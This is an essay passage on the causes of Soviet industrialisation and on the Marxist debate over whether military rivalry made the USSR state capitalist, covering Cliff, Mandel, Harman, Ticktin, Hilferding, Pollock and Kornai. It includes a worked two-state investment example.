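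The official statements also named building socialism as an aim, usually listing it before defence. Kontorovich answers that, in industry, building socialism was easier than preparing for defence. Private firms produced less than a tenth of industrial output in 1927, and the government could declare socialism complete by changing the definition. It could not declare its aircraft adequate in the same way, because foreign experts could compare them with their own. Kontorovich excludes collectivisation from this argument, which is a large exclusion because the campaign against private farming was the most violent part of the programme.

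Kontorovich concedes that public declarations do not settle what leaders wanted. This is especially true of a resolution from the year of the war scare. But some historians who worked in the Soviet archives after 1991 support his view. Harrison names David Stone and Lennart Samuelson among those who stress external security. In his own account, the Red Army raised its wartime requirements at each review, and the planners then turned them into larger arms programmes.

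Alexander Erlich, who wrote a history of the industrialisation debate in 1960, doubted the military explanation. He saw no sign that war was close in 1927 or 1928, and argued that leaders who expected one soon would hardly have launched a plan that threw the country into turmoil and left it more vulnerable. Kontorovich replies that Stalin was thinking in decades, as his list of defeats since the Mongols indicates. That answers the objection that war was not close, but it does not explain why a government afraid of losing a war would risk the famine that killed around six million people in the early 1930s, or provoke the peasants whose sons would fill its army.

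Having a military motive is also different from being forced to arm. In Japan, output of producer goods rose by 83 per cent between 1930 and 1936, while output of consumer goods rose by 33 per cent. In Germany in the 1930s, consumption stagnated while investment, steel production and government spending grew quickly. Kontorovich uses both cases to show that rearming countries favour heavy industry even when they don't follow Soviet economics. Most industry in both countries remained privately owned, so the pattern does not depend on who owns the factories.

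But Germany and Japan were preparing to conquer their neighbours, though nobody was forcing them to. Kontorovich complains that Western historians assumed Soviet rearmament was purely defensive. He mentions other possible motives, including a belief that a showdown with capitalism was inevitable, a wish to help revolutions abroad and ordinary great-power ambition. In 1939 and 1940 the Red Army took territory from Poland, Romania and Finland and occupied the Baltic states. If ambition was the motive, the Soviet leaders had chosen to compete, although the strength of foreign armies still determined how many tanks they needed.

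The evidence suggests that fear of other states, based partly on real threats and partly on doctrine, explains why Soviet leaders wanted heavy industry and kept putting it ahead of consumption. It explains much less about why they abandoned the New Economic Policy in 1928, when no attack was near. The grain shortage and Stalin's struggle with Bukharin better explain that decision.

### Whether a slower path was possible

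Economists have tried to estimate what would have happened under other policies by building a model that reproduces the economy's actual growth, changing one policy in it and comparing the results. Allen (2005) did this for the years after 1928 in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*. He attributes most of the rapid growth to the expansion of industries making producer goods and to the soft budget constraint, under which the state covered the losses of factories that spent more than they earned. He finds that collectivisation had contributed only slightly to growth by the late 1930s.

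Allen also finds that the Soviet Union grew quickly compared with countries that were at a similar stage of development in the 1920s. He thinks the tsarist economy would probably have done worse. By his figures, consumption grew in the 1930s along with investment and weapons. Harrison, who measures from 1913, finds that consumption had barely increased by 1940. Their starting years explain part of the difference, since Allen's figures leave out any change in living standards between 1913 and 1928.

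Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski ask, as the historian Alec Nove did in 1962, whether Russia could have industrialised in the late 1920s and 1930s without Stalin's economic policies. They use a neoclassical growth model, which explains an economy's output by its capital and labour and how productively it uses them. Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* describes their view as far less positive than Allen's picture of the Soviet Union as one of the world's most successful developing countries.

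Studies like these can show whether a policy was necessary for growth, but they are less useful for deciding whether it was necessary for survival, because an economy can produce more by 1940 and still have too few tanks. Growth models also cannot show whether Germany would have attacked a weaker or a stronger Soviet Union, or what Stalin believed in 1928.

Allen's result helps to separate collectivisation from the rest of the programme. If collectivisation added little to growth, the need to catch up with foreign industry was a poor reason for it. Harrison separately argues that it did little or nothing to cover the immediate costs of industrialisation, partly because the state had to replace millions of lost horses with tractors. But collectivisation did have a military use. Before it, peasants decided how much to eat and sold what was left. Afterwards the state took its share first, so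 it could feed the army in a war even if the farmers went hungry. A higher price for grain might also have secured food, but peasants would still have decided how much to sell.

Wartime results were also mixed. Harrison counts the Soviet Union as one of only two major economies that mastered mass production during the war. In *Hammer and Rifle*, Stone (2000) argues that militarising the economy, which was meant to protect the country, nearly destroyed its security at the start of the war, and that the rigid system this left behind later undermined the Soviet state.

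Harrison also reports an index of national power that combines total population, urban population, steel and iron production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Russia had 11.6 per cent of the world total in 1913, and the Soviet Union had 13.7 per cent in 1940. It gained on the United States and drew further ahead of Britain. But Germany was accumulating too, and its share rose from 14.3 to 17.1 per cent. On this measure, the Soviet Union was further behind Germany in 1940, a year before the German invasion, than Russia had been in 1913.

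## Tony Cliff's argument that military rivalry made the Soviet Union capitalist

Cliff argued that a state that owned everything inside its borders was still in the position of a capitalist firm, because other states could destroy it if it fell behind. Fear of foreign armies helps explain why Soviet leaders invested so much, but it does not settle whether their economy was capitalist.

Cliff developed the theory during a dispute among followers of Trotsky. Trotsky had called the Soviet Union a degenerated workers' state, meaning a non-capitalist economy ruled by a bureaucracy that had taken power from the workers. After 1945 the Soviet army brought Eastern Europe under similar regimes. As the British Marxist Derek Howl (1990) explains in *The law of value and the USSR*, if this had overthrown capitalism there, an army had done what Marxists said only workers could do. Cliff answered that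 there had been no workers' state to copy. He first set out this argument in 1948 in a 142-page duplicated document, as he recalls in *Trotskyism after Trotsky*, and published a revised and enlarged edition in 1964.

### One big factory

Cliff first examined the Soviet economy as if no other country existed. He wrote that a shortage of shoes might raise their price in Soviet shops or on the black market but, unlike in a market economy, factories would not make more. High profits on shoes could not draw capital from machinery either, because the state owned both industries and decided how much capital each received.

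He made the same point about a tractor factory and the steel plant that supplied it. In a market economy these would be independent businesses, connected only by sales. In the Soviet Union one authority directed both, so Cliff saw only a difference of degree between sending steel to the tractor factory and moving parts around inside it. Prices existed, but planners used them mainly to keep count. A pharaoh could divide his slaves between food, irrigation and pyramids by counting heads, but Soviet industry was too complicated for that, so its planners needed a common measure for labour, fuel and machines.

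Cliff argued that even labour was not really for sale, because workers had only one possible employer and the plan fixed total real wages in advance by fixing the output of consumer goods. If factories paid out more money than planned, prices rose and workers as a whole could buy no more than before.

Cliff concluded that the law of value did not govern the Soviet economy from within. No enterprise had to invest to protect itself from another, and the whole country might as well have been "one big factory managed directly from one centre". This was a large concession. Bolshevik Tendency's *Tony Cliff's Family Tree* (2020), a hostile account, points out that it left only the drive to accumulate and military competition with the West as grounds for calling the country capitalist.

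### What the planners could not decide

Cliff then asked why the planners divided the country's labour as they did. Without foreign competition, he wrote, their choice would have been "absolutely arbitrary". This is an exaggeration, since they would still have had to feed people and replace worn-out machines, although nobody would have punished them for choosing to grow slowly.

In Cliff's view, rivalry with other states put the Soviet Union's rulers in the position of a factory owner who gives the orders in his factory but has to give the ones competition requires. Like Bukharin in his account of state-capitalist trusts, Cliff argued that a country could remain capitalist even if a single owner held all its capital. In *Russia: A Marxist analysis*, he claimed that no Marxist theorist had doubted that this was possible as long as competition on the world market continued.

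The Soviet Union hardly took part in the world market, which was a difficulty for Cliff's argument. In the trade figures in his *State Capitalism in Russia*, a later edition of the same book, imports and exports together in 1937 came to a third of their 1930 value and a quarter of their 1913 value, at current prices. Soviet industry was too backward to flood foreign markets, and the state's monopoly of foreign trade kept foreign goods out. Only military power could break that monopoly, so Cliff argued that the competition was mainly military.

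Cliff argued that the Soviet Union was capitalist even though competition with armed rivals required it to produce specific use values, such as tanks and aircraft. He saw these weapons as a means of winning that competition, as profits are for a firm. In the 1948 text, he wrote that the law of value "expresses itself in its opposite".

The number and quality of a country's tanks depend on its steel, its machine tools and how much its workers produce in an hour, so a state that competes in weapons has to keep up in most of heavy industry as well. Cliff said that this pressure raised three ratios:

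- the surplus that workers produce, relative to their wages;
- spending on machinery, buildings and materials, relative to wages;
- the output of producer goods, relative to consumer goods.

Commercial competition would raise the same ratios by forcing the country to cut its costs. In 1948 Cliff wrote that purely military competition would have "exactly the same" results. In the 1964 edition he wrote only that "the same tendencies would manifest themselves", which is easier to defend because a firm with high costs loses customers, while an army may accept expensive tanks if enough arrive in time. In a passage added to that edition, Cliff himself wrote that a war economy has little need to cut costs for commercial reasons and mainly needs greater quantities.

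Cliff's evidence that consumption had been held back was the share of producer goods in gross Soviet industrial output, which rose from 32.8 per cent in 1927–28 to 53.3 per cent in 1932, 61 per cent in 1940 and 68.8 per cent in 1950. Ken Tarbuck, a Marxist critic, objected in *The Theory of State Capitalism* (1969) that Cliff should have used net figures, because gross output does not show how much of the equipment was new accumulation and how much replaced what production had used up. He also noticed that Cliff's share for 1913 was 44.3 per cent, which by Cliff's own test would mean that Russia under the tsar had not been capitalist. The figures do show a rapid shift towards heavy industry, but holding back consumption is not enough to identify capitalism, since, as Tarbuck said, a farmer who saves seed for the spring also consumes less than he could.

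### An invented example with two states

In a hypothetical example of how the pressure would work, two hostile states, A and B, each produce 100 units a year and spend a tenth of their output on arms. B invests more than A, and in both countries every four units of investment add one unit to the next year's output.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Investment | 20 | 32 |
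| Arms | 10 | 10 |
| Consumption | 70 | 58 |
| Annual growth | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Output after ten years | 163 | 216 |
| Cost of B's arms as a share of output | 13 per cent | 10 per cent |

At first the people of A live better and their army is just as strong. After ten years B can buy about 22 units of arms with a tenth of its output, and A has to spend over 13 per cent of its output to match that. If both continue this way, A has to spend almost 18 per cent after twenty years and 23 per cent after thirty.

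A's planners can take the extra money from consumption, accept a weaker army, or cut investment and grow even more slowly. They can also raise investment to 32 at the start, which cuts consumption by 12 units immediately but keeps the defence burden at 10 per cent. Planners who would prefer to invest 20 therefore have a reason to invest 32 once B does. If B then raises investment to 40, they face the same choice again.

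However, high investment does not prove that a rival forced it. B grows so much faster that its people consume more than A's after about six years, assuming A keeps matching B's arms. A government with no enemies might choose B's plan for that reason alone. Rivalry would be easier to detect later, if leaders wanted to shift output to consumers but did not dare.

The example also assumes that extra investment remains equally productive and that A needs as many weapons as B, though a country that only wants to defend itself may need fewer. The calculation is the same whoever owns the factories, which supports Cliff's claim that nationalisation leaves the pressure in place. But this also makes the pressure a poor test of whether a country is capitalist, because two socialist states that feared each other would face it too.

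### If one state ruled the world

Cliff accepted that a single world state would be free of this pressure. If Stalin's bureaucracy could unite the world under its rule, he wrote in 1948, people would live under a system of exploitation not subject to the law of value. He cited Bukharin, who had reached the same conclusion about a world trust.

Cliff saw no reason to think that such a system could exist. If it ever did, he said, one would have to conclude that Marxism was wrong, because capitalism would have led to a new class society instead of socialism. In the 1964 edition, he replaced this admission with one bracketed sentence saying that national and social conflicts made such a world empire very unlikely. Neither version gives much of an argument, and the earlier one relies largely on confidence that workers could still make a revolution.

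Cliff's argument implies that the compulsion behind Soviet capitalism came from the existence of several competing states. If the Soviet Union had absorbed its last rival and changed nothing at home, the same officials would have run the same factories and workers would have had no more say than before, yet in Cliff's terms the economy would have stopped being capitalist. Nationalising everything inside one country therefore cannot end the compulsion, and a government could hold complete power over its own economy and still be subject to it.

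Cliff agreed with Bukharin that a state capitalist economy would practically stagnate once it had caught up and had all the machinery it needed. He thought that preparations for war had so far kept the Soviet Union from reaching that point. His theory therefore implies that planners should have less reason to accumulate when military rivalry eases, which one can check without a world state.

### Whether weapons can take the place of commodities

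Cliff claimed that rivalry with other states compelled Soviet leaders to put accumulation before consumption, and that this compulsion made the Soviet Union capitalist. The first claim needs evidence about how Soviet leaders made decisions, while the second depends mostly on what capitalism is. Many of his Marxist critics accepted much of the first claim but rejected the second.

Tarbuck objected that Cliff had confused competition with exchange. In Marx's theory, a product's value depends on the labour that society needs on average to make it. Tarbuck held that only exchange can establish products' relative values, and the Soviet Union and the United States did not exchange tanks with each other. If any kind of competition were enough, he wrote, the law of value would also apply to the Olympic Games. He added that a Soviet economy governed by this law would have invested in consumer goods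 and agriculture, which were more profitable, and imported most of its industrial goods.

Cliff could have accepted that last point, since he had already said that profits did not direct Soviet investment. But it shows how far he had stretched Marx's law of value, which explains how labour gets distributed when nobody plans it. Cliff was using it to explain why planners chose a particular plan.

Ernest Mandel, a leading theorist of the Fourth International, which Trotsky had founded, made a related objection in a pamphlet against Michael Kidron, an economist in Cliff's group. Mandel (1969) argued that capitalism requires land, labour and equipment all to be commodities and firms to have to sell what they make. The owner of a ship full of shoes cannot buy more leather or pay more wages until somebody buys the shoes. Soviet factories were not under that pressure, so he argued that they accumulated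 machines but not capital. He also thought it absurd that trade with the advanced capitalist countries, at about 1 per cent of output, could govern the rest of the economy. Tarbuck's figures support him, putting all Soviet foreign trade at 0.7 per cent of national income in 1940 and 3.9 per cent in 1964.

Chris Harman, another member of Cliff's group, replied to Mandel in *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandel* (1969). He said that a small amount of trade might still supply something essential. He added that if the amount of trade determined whether a country was capitalist, Cuba would be capitalist and Russia would not, because Cuba was devoting most of its productive resources to sugar for the world market.

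His main reply was that much of Western industry did not fit Mandel's definition either. Lenin had written that a capitalist who works for the defence ministry "does not 'work' for the market at all". Cliff had made the same point about Krupp, which sold guns to the German state, which paid with taxes and loans raised from the whole economy. Tarbuck answered that an arms company still hires workers and sells weapons to make a profit. This matters because the Soviet state could keep an arms plant open for decades without a profit.

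Harman therefore proposed another definition, that products become commodities when competition forces each producer to keep reorganising its work to match changes elsewhere. The departments of a large monopoly do not sell parts to one another, but in the long run competition outside the company still determines how many parts they make and how. He compared the law of value to the law of gravity. Air resistance keeps a falling object from accelerating at exactly 32 feet per second per second, but one has to start from that law to understand its fall.

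Howl tried to show that Soviet officials compared their production with the West's. He cited the Soviet economist V. Kossov, who wrote that labour productivity in industry had risen from 44 per cent of the American level in 1960 to 55 per cent in 1986. In agriculture it had long been stuck at 20 to 25 per cent. Howl argued that this comparison had the same social role as a market, because it measured Soviet labour against labour elsewhere.

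The figures show that officials watched the United States closely, but comparing productivity is not the same as competing in a market. In a market, each firm that wastes labour loses money. Military defeat threatens a whole country at once, and decades may pass without a war. Howl himself said that Soviet enterprises did not go bankrupt and that labour therefore stayed in backward industries. Military competition may push a government to invest more overall while doing little to make any particular factory efficient.

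Mandel (1970), in *The Mystifications of State Capitalism*, complained that Harman had not said which economic laws governed state capitalism, if not those Marx had found. In a passage Howl quotes, he also asked through what economic mechanism the arms race determined Soviet development. Howl answered that the arms race worked through the bureaucracy's political decisions. This is plausible, but it means that the strength of the pressure depended on what Soviet leaders believed about their rivals.

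### Rome, Carthage and a workers' state

States armed against each other long before capitalism existed. Mandel cited the rivalries between Rome and Carthage and between Venice and Byzantium to argue that competition alone does not produce a drive to accumulate capital. In those societies techniques changed slowly and markets were narrow, so the wealthy had little reason to put money into industry and instead hoarded it, lent it at interest or bought land.

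Harman agreed that the rivalry between Rome and Carthage was not capitalist. Neither side, he argued, continually reorganised its work to keep pace with changes in the other's production, whereas Soviet and Western producers did. This is a good answer about the ancient world, and it identifies what was new. When weapons depend on industrial technology, a country that does not develop its industry will eventually lose its military strength. But the answer would apply to any industrial state with an industrial enemy, whatever its form of government.

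Mandel gave a modern example of that case. He imagined that the workers of General Motors had expropriated its owners and begun to produce for their own needs, selling at most 1 per cent of their output outside. The capitalist world around them would threaten to take the company back. The workers would have to divert part of their output to increasingly advanced weapons, and they would revise their plans to avoid falling too far behind. Mandel said this would be true whether the workers ran the company democratically or "a hideous gang of foremen and engineers" had seized power. He saw no reason to call either version capitalist.

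In the example, most of Cliff's first claim holds but the second does not. Tarbuck also argued that, on Cliff's reasoning, any workers' state under threat of attack would be state capitalist because it would need arms. It would follow that no stable workers' state could exist as long as one capitalist country survived.

Howl accepted that a workers' state would have to arm. But he said its workers would decide for themselves how much consumption to give up and would put the interests of workers in other countries first, whereas in the Soviet Union the same sacrifice served a blind drive to accumulate.

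This reply defends the workers' state but weakens the theory. If a democratic country can face the same enemies without becoming capitalist, outside pressure alone cannot make an economy capitalist. It must also matter who decides, and for what purpose. The reply also suggests that the pressure leaves some room for choice. In the invented example, elected delegates in state A would have to spend as much as a dictator to match B's arms. They might decide to accept a smaller army or seek a settlement, but a dictator could do that too.

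### Whether the economy had a motor of its own

If the pressure came entirely from abroad, it is hard to see what was capitalist about the Soviet economy itself. Tarbuck was astonished by the idea that a social system could operate without one of its most fundamental laws working inside it. Mandel added that foreign pressure does not turn a country capitalist unless it changes how people produce. He said India and China were drawn into the world market centuries before they became capitalist.

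Mandel's account of what drove Soviet managers also had a weakness. He wrote that they cared about their standard of living and were under no economic compulsion to maximise output, but also that the "inner logic" of a planned economy called for maximising it. Harman replied that people decide whether a plan aims at high output or low. He argued that the comfort of officials could not explain why the country needed hundreds of millions of tons of iron and steel, and concluded that the reason had to be pressure from ruling classes abroad.

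Harman was right about plans, but he reached his conclusion too quickly. Soviet leaders also wanted to defeat rivals in the party, control the peasants and build socialism as they understood it. Howl reports that Cliff's party dated state capitalism from 1928, when it believed foreign competition became the main influence on the economy. That date is awkward because the grain shortage and Stalin's struggle with Bukharin explain the change in policy that year better than any military danger does.

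Tarbuck also complained that Cliff had devoted 29 pages to economic crises without saying what a Soviet one would look like. Later supporters tried to fill the gap. In Howl's account, which draws on Harman's work on Poland, competition with the West led officials to begin more projects than the country had the resources to finish. Shortages spread and some projects stopped. The government then concentrated on a few projects, and growth could resume once these were complete. So a Soviet crisis involved too much investment instead of the unsold goods of a Western crisis. This may describe what happened, but ministries that did not bear their factories' losses would probably have started too many projects even without foreign rivalry.

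Other writers looked for capitalism inside the country. Aufheben's *What was the USSR?* (2005) concluded that the Soviet Union was state capitalist but with a deformed law of value. In a 1981 article that Howl summarises, Alex Callinicos, a philosopher in Cliff's party, challenged Cliff's claim that Soviet workers did not really sell their labour. Soviet enterprises hardly competed with foreign ones for workers, so if wage labour was real, there had to be a labour market inside the country.

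There is good evidence that the Soviet Union had a labour market. Workers changed jobs often, even in the 1930s, and managers hoarded labour in case their superiors suddenly demanded more output. The state offered higher pay for work in the far north, and oil workers in Siberia could earn up to three times the national average. It would have had little reason to do so if it could send people wherever it wanted. The labour camps were a system of slavery, as Howl says, but he argues that they supplemented wage labour rather than replacing it.

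This evidence makes the Soviet Union look more capitalist than Cliff had allowed, and less like one big factory. It also changes his theory. Howl wrote that the theory held only if wage labour dominated in the Soviet Union, so competition between states was no longer enough to make an economy capitalist.

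## Other explanations of the Soviet economy and what each implies about control

Once Cliff's supporters accepted that wage labour was essential to their theory, they had to consider whether some of the pressure to accumulate came from inside Soviet factories. Other Marxists thought most of it did. Several writers denied that the Soviet economy was under capitalist pressure at all, and the Hungarian economist János Kornai traced overinvestment to managers who lost nothing when their projects failed. These writers disagree about which pressures would remain after a state took control of an industry.

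### Command over workers

C. L. R. James, a Marxist from Trinidad, and Dunayevskaya led a small group of American Trotskyists. In 1950 they and Grace Lee set out their theory in James's *State Capitalism and World Revolution*. They argued that people who do not control their work will resist any increase in productivity, because they expect it to leave them worse off. Production could then advance only by adding machinery at the expense of workers, which would renew the conflict. James thought this was true whether a private company or the state owned the plant.

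Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-born philosopher in Paris, held a similar view. He thought the main conflict in both East and West was between people who gave orders and people who carried them out. Managers tried to take every decision away from workers, yet depended on workers' initiative to keep production going. He signed a 1956 preface to James's book under the name Chaulieu, though the preface's signers did not endorse every detail of the book.

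In *An Analysis of Russian Economy*, Dunayevskaya (1942) used Soviet statistics for 1928 to 1941 and found that the output of means of production had grown faster than the output of consumer goods, while living standards had fallen rapidly. In the part published in 1943, she examined how the state collected its revenue. A party resolution of December 1929 had called for a single tax on profits, but in practice the state collected both a profits tax, which supplied 9 to 12 per cent of its budget, and a turnover tax on goods, which brought in far more. In *The Nature of the Russian Economy*, Dunayevskaya (1946) took the growth of heavy industry and the growing misery of workers as proof that the law of value governed the country.

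These trends fit her theory and Cliff's equally well, because a government arming against a rival would also favour heavy industry and tax consumers to pay for it.

She also found evidence in Soviet textbooks. In 1944 the *American Economic Review* published her translation of a Soviet article stating that the law of value operated under socialism, which official economists had denied for years. James's group reported that the teaching of political economy had stopped for years because students who read *Capital* could not tell how its account of money and wages differed from what they saw around them.

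Howard and King recount that two economists replied to Dunayevskaya. Paul Baran said that the Soviet state set prices, quantities and the allocation of labour, so the official talk of "value" was only confused terminology. Oscar Lange accepted that the law of value could guide socialist planners, but denied that it implied exploitation. In Marx's theory, small independent producers who employ nobody also exchange goods according to their value. Lange's argument weakens Dunayevskaya's case because, even if the Soviet admission were true, it would not show that the economy was capitalist.

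Revolts by workers are better evidence for the theory. A preface to the 1968 edition of James's book cites the 1953 rising in East Germany and the workers' councils that Hungarians formed in 1956. It also describes American car workers who went on strike in 1955, after their union had won a new unemployment benefit, and presented tens of thousands of local grievances about life in the factory. These cases suggest that neither nationalisation nor higher pay ends the struggle over who controls work.

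James's group had more trouble explaining why this struggle should force anyone to invest. A state that owned everything and had no rivals could keep its old machines, accept slow growth and still give the orders. Walter Daum, an American Trotskyist in the same tradition, argued in 1990 that the drive to accumulate came from class struggle, not from competition. Main and Heath, in *Walter Daum*, objected that his definition of capitalism was so broad that he was bound to find it in the Soviet Union.

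James and Dunayevskaya also considered foreign rivalry. In *The Invading Socialist Society* (1947), they called the imperialism of state capitalism the key to understanding the imperialism of their time. But in their theory, only workers' control of production would end the conflict inside the factories, even if there were a lasting peace. This is hard to check because Soviet troops suppressed the Hungarian revolution before the workers' councils could show how they would have invested. Yugoslavia had official workers' councils, but the 1968 preface dismissed them as a way for workers to "participate in their own exploitation".

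### Competition among Soviet enterprises

Paresh Chattopadhyay, an economist who stayed close to Marx's texts, thought that Cliff had no need to look abroad for competition, because it already existed within the Soviet economy. Although the state was legally the only owner, Chattopadhyay argued that its enterprises remained separate units that employed wage workers and exchanged products with one another. In his reading of Marx, that was enough to make them competing capitals.

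Soviet enterprises competed for workers, as Howl's evidence shows. They also competed with each other for steel and new workshops. If this was capitalist competition, the Soviet economy would have remained under pressure to accumulate even if the Soviet Union had defeated every foreign rival.

Soviet enterprises competed differently from private firms. *The Soviet type Economy as State Capitalism* explains that they received quotas for what they used and made, and that bonuses for fulfilling the plan were almost the only official profits they could keep. A successful enterprise therefore could not simply reinvest its profits and expand at the expense of a weaker one, and the weaker one did not go bankrupt. Because both depended on officials for their growth, a director had more to gain from persuading a ministry than from cutting costs.

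### A plan in the hands of a bureaucracy

In his theory of the degenerated workers' state, Trotsky treated nationalised industry and planning as real gains from the revolution. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), he explained the bureaucracy's power by scarcity. When a shop has too few goods, people queue, and a long queue needs a policeman to keep order. Trotsky compared the bureaucracy to that policeman, who also makes sure he gets his own share.

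Trotsky saw the bureaucracy as a parasitic caste, not a ruling class. Officials could live well, but they could not sell a factory or leave it to their children. According to Le Blanc's *Theories of Stalinism*, Trotsky's remedy was a political revolution that would keep state ownership and restore multiparty democracy. He thought planning could not work efficiently without democracy. Mandel later built on Trotsky's theory in his replies to Cliff's group.

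Supporters of the state-capitalism theory replied that inheritance matters less than control. They argued that a country would still be capitalist if its government taxed away the whole estate of every capitalist who died and resold the shares. Howard and King answer that no Western government has ever successfully imposed taxes close to this level, which suggests that owners care a lot about inheritance.

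Trotsky also used his theory to predict that part of the bureaucracy would try to restore private property, probably under a fascist regime. After the war, Communist parties instead nationalised industry across Eastern Europe. James took this as proof that they were enemies of private property who wanted to rule in its place. Aufheben report that many Trotskyists felt vindicated when private ownership returned to Russia after 1991. But it returned more than fifty years after Trotsky's book, and not under a fascist regime. Trotsky was right that state property was insecure in the hands of officials who could not own it, but he underestimated how long they would defend it.

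Hillel Ticktin, a Marxist who specialised in the Soviet economy, thought that it had neither a market nor real planning, and that its main feature was waste. Officials issued orders but did not get what they had ordered. Workers had no say in politics, but they had considerable control over how hard they worked, because managers were short of labour and could hardly threaten to dismiss them. Howard and King cite his example of the committees that set work norms. These included manual workers, and managers colluded with them to avoid trouble, so the workers largely determined the pace. That made it difficult to introduce new technology.

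This helps to explain why the Soviet Union built so much heavy industry and got so little from it. A tractor that keeps breaking down needs more spare parts, more repair workers and eventually another tractor, so some of the output of heavy industry only kept heavy industry going. Cliff had used the rising share of producer goods as evidence of accumulation, but on Ticktin's account part of that increase was waste.

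Ticktin's view also counts against James and Castoriadis, since managers who have to bargain over every norm have little command over their workers. But he probably went too far, because Soviet factories mass-produced weapons during the war with Germany, which would have been impossible if the leaders could not direct production. He also denied that Soviet workers sold their labour power, despite the evidence of a labour market. His theory is most useful as a warning that a state may acquire an industry, and the legal right to make every decision in it, without being able to make people carry them out.

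### Politics in command

Hilferding, who had once written about organised capitalism, concluded in a 1940 article that a state that owned all the means of production had abolished capitalism. He was answering R. L. Worrall, a British Trotskyist who thought Soviet officials did the same job as capitalists because they accumulated capital. Hilferding's article appeared in a Paris journal of the Mensheviks, the Russian socialists whom the Bolsheviks had driven into exile (Liebich, 1987). *State capitalist or totalitarian state economy* (2019) by Worrall and Hilferding reprints the exchange.

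In *State Capitalism or Totalitarian State Economy*, Hilferding (1940) argued, as Cliff later did, that planners rather than prices directed Soviet production and investment. Prices and wages determined only how much each person received. Hilferding called this a "consumers' economy", even though the country had cut consumption severely. He meant that production served needs rather than profit, but he added that the state decided what counted as a need.

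Hilferding also denied that the bureaucracy ruled. It included everyone from generals to postal workers, had no means of making a common decision, and took its orders from Stalin. Hilferding's best evidence was the purges, in which Stalin had thousands of industrial managers shot. Killing them would have been harder if they had belonged to a class that owned the economy. Hilferding concluded that a few people at the top shaped the economy according to their own ideas about how to keep and strengthen their power.

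The German council communist Paul Mattick (1941) held the opposite view of fascism, calling its economy a direct result of earlier capitalist competition. But he had to explain why the most complete totalitarian system had appeared in Russia and not in an older capitalist country. Hilferding had less difficulty with Russia, because he thought a state could become a power in its own right. He developed this idea in the south of France in a manuscript he never finished, as Banaji (2016) explains in *Excerpts from Hilferding's Unfinished Project "The Problem of History"*. The Vichy government handed him over to the Nazis, and he died in a Gestapo prison in February 1941.

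If Hilferding was right, foreign rivals affect an economy only through what its rulers believe and want. Howl came close to this view when he conceded that the arms race worked through the bureaucracy's political decisions. But Hilferding said little about why rulers wanted what they did, and a dictator who believes he will lose a war without more steel is not simply following a whim. The theory also relied heavily on Stalin, and the Soviet economic system outlived him by nearly forty years. If his wishes had determined it, his death should have changed it more.

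Friedrich Pollock's model, in which a general plan replaces the market, rests on a similar idea. In *State Capitalism* (1978), a reprint of his 1941 essay, the government overrules any private interest that conflicts with the plan. Owners may keep their shares, but they merely collect the income the state allows them. The ruling group seeks power rather than profit, and the state motivates everyone else with rewards and with political terror, which replaces the fear of unemployment. Pollock based the model largely on Nazi Germany and admitted that it was doubtful whether such a system existed or could exist.

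Pollock found no economic law that could stop this system from working. Critics said it would stagnate, because planners without competitors would have no reason to improve their technology. He answered that they would have competitors abroad. A ruling group that wanted to keep its power would need a strong army, which would depend on technology, and a country whose technical progress slowed might lose a war. Stagnation would become a serious problem only when one state controlled the whole world.

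Pollock disagreed with Cliff less than their definitions suggest, because he thought military rivalry would put democracies under pressure too. A democratic government that controlled its economy might be safe from revolt, but it would still have to arm until every totalitarian state had become a democracy.

Pollock also suggested that dictators might want the rivalry between states to continue. Higher living standards would give people more leisure and education, and so more chance to criticise the regime. An arms race would keep everyone employed without making them better off, and a foreign threat would help justify the dictatorship. In a single world state, that justification would disappear. With full employment, living standards would rise despite even enormous public works, so Pollock thought the dictatorship could not last. Bukharin and Cliff, by contrast, expected exploitation to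 survive in a world state.

This part of the argument is speculative, and some Soviet evidence contradicts it. The war scares of the 1920s increased discontent, perhaps because a foreign threat also reminds people that defeat might bring a dictator down. Pollock was also too confident about planning. He wrote that the arguments against its economic efficiency no longer held, and he saw the government's ability to spread the losses from a mistake over the whole economy as an advantage.

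### Managers who could not fail

Kornai thought that socialist enterprises invested too much because they had a soft budget constraint, meaning that a subsidy, a new loan or a tax reduction would cover their losses. He called the result investment hunger. Socialist directors wanted to expand because a larger enterprise brought prestige and power, and because they believed in the importance of their work. Private managers want to expand too, but they also fear bankruptcy. Socialist directors did not, so they asked for as much as their superiors would give them.

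Suppose a new factory costs 100 million roubles and its products are equally likely to be worth 150 million or 30 million. The average return is 90 million, a loss of 10 million, so an owner spending his own money would refuse to build it. But a director has a strong reason to apply for the funds if he will be promoted when the factory succeeds and his ministry will cover the 70 million loss when it fails.

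If twenty directors do the same, the state spends 2,000 million and can expect to get back 1,800 million. If the ministry has money for only ten factories, the directors compete to be chosen. They can improve their chances by understating the cost, because the ministry will probably not abandon a half-built factory. The country then starts more projects than it can finish, whether or not it has a foreign rival.

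Hungary provides useful evidence because it ended compulsory targets but kept state ownership. From 1968 the government no longer gave enterprises output quotas or allocated their supplies, according to Naked Capitalism's *The Forgotten Vision of Market Socialism* (2018). But each enterprise still belonged to a ministry, which alone could close, merge or reorganise it. The reform was supposed to make enterprises answer to the market, but Howard and King report that after nearly two decades Kornai still found "millions of micro-interventions" by officials. Enterprises had not become independent, and their directors could still hope for rescue.

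However, Kornai's theory explains why directors asked for investment better than it explains why governments approved it. The Soviet leaders could refuse, as they did in 1932. Investment hunger also doesn't explain which industries got priority. The director of a shoe factory wanted investment as much as the director of a steelworks did, but the steelworks usually got the money. Fear of foreign armies explains that preference better.

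Allen found that soft budgets contributed to Soviet growth in the 1930s, when factories could put many underemployed peasants to work. Keeping a wasteful factory open probably did more harm later, when workers were scarce.

Military rivalry can also make the problem worse, because a government that fears an attack cannot credibly threaten to close its only tank factory, and the factory's director knows it. Kornai's theory therefore implies that a state that takes over an industry to compete may remove one pressure to expand and create another. Peace would weaken the case for rescuing arms factories, but directors would keep asking for money until the government let some enterprises fail.

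### What the theories predict

Marcel van der Linden surveyed this whole debate, including work by more than a hundred writers, in *Western Marxism and the Soviet Union* (van der Linden, 2007). He distinguished three classical theories: the degenerated workers' state, state capitalism, and bureaucratic collectivism, which held that officials had become the ruling class of a new kind of society. Le Blanc reports that van der Linden judged that none of the three fits orthodox Marxism. Van der Linden also found that only a few attempts to understand Soviet society had solid empirical foundations.

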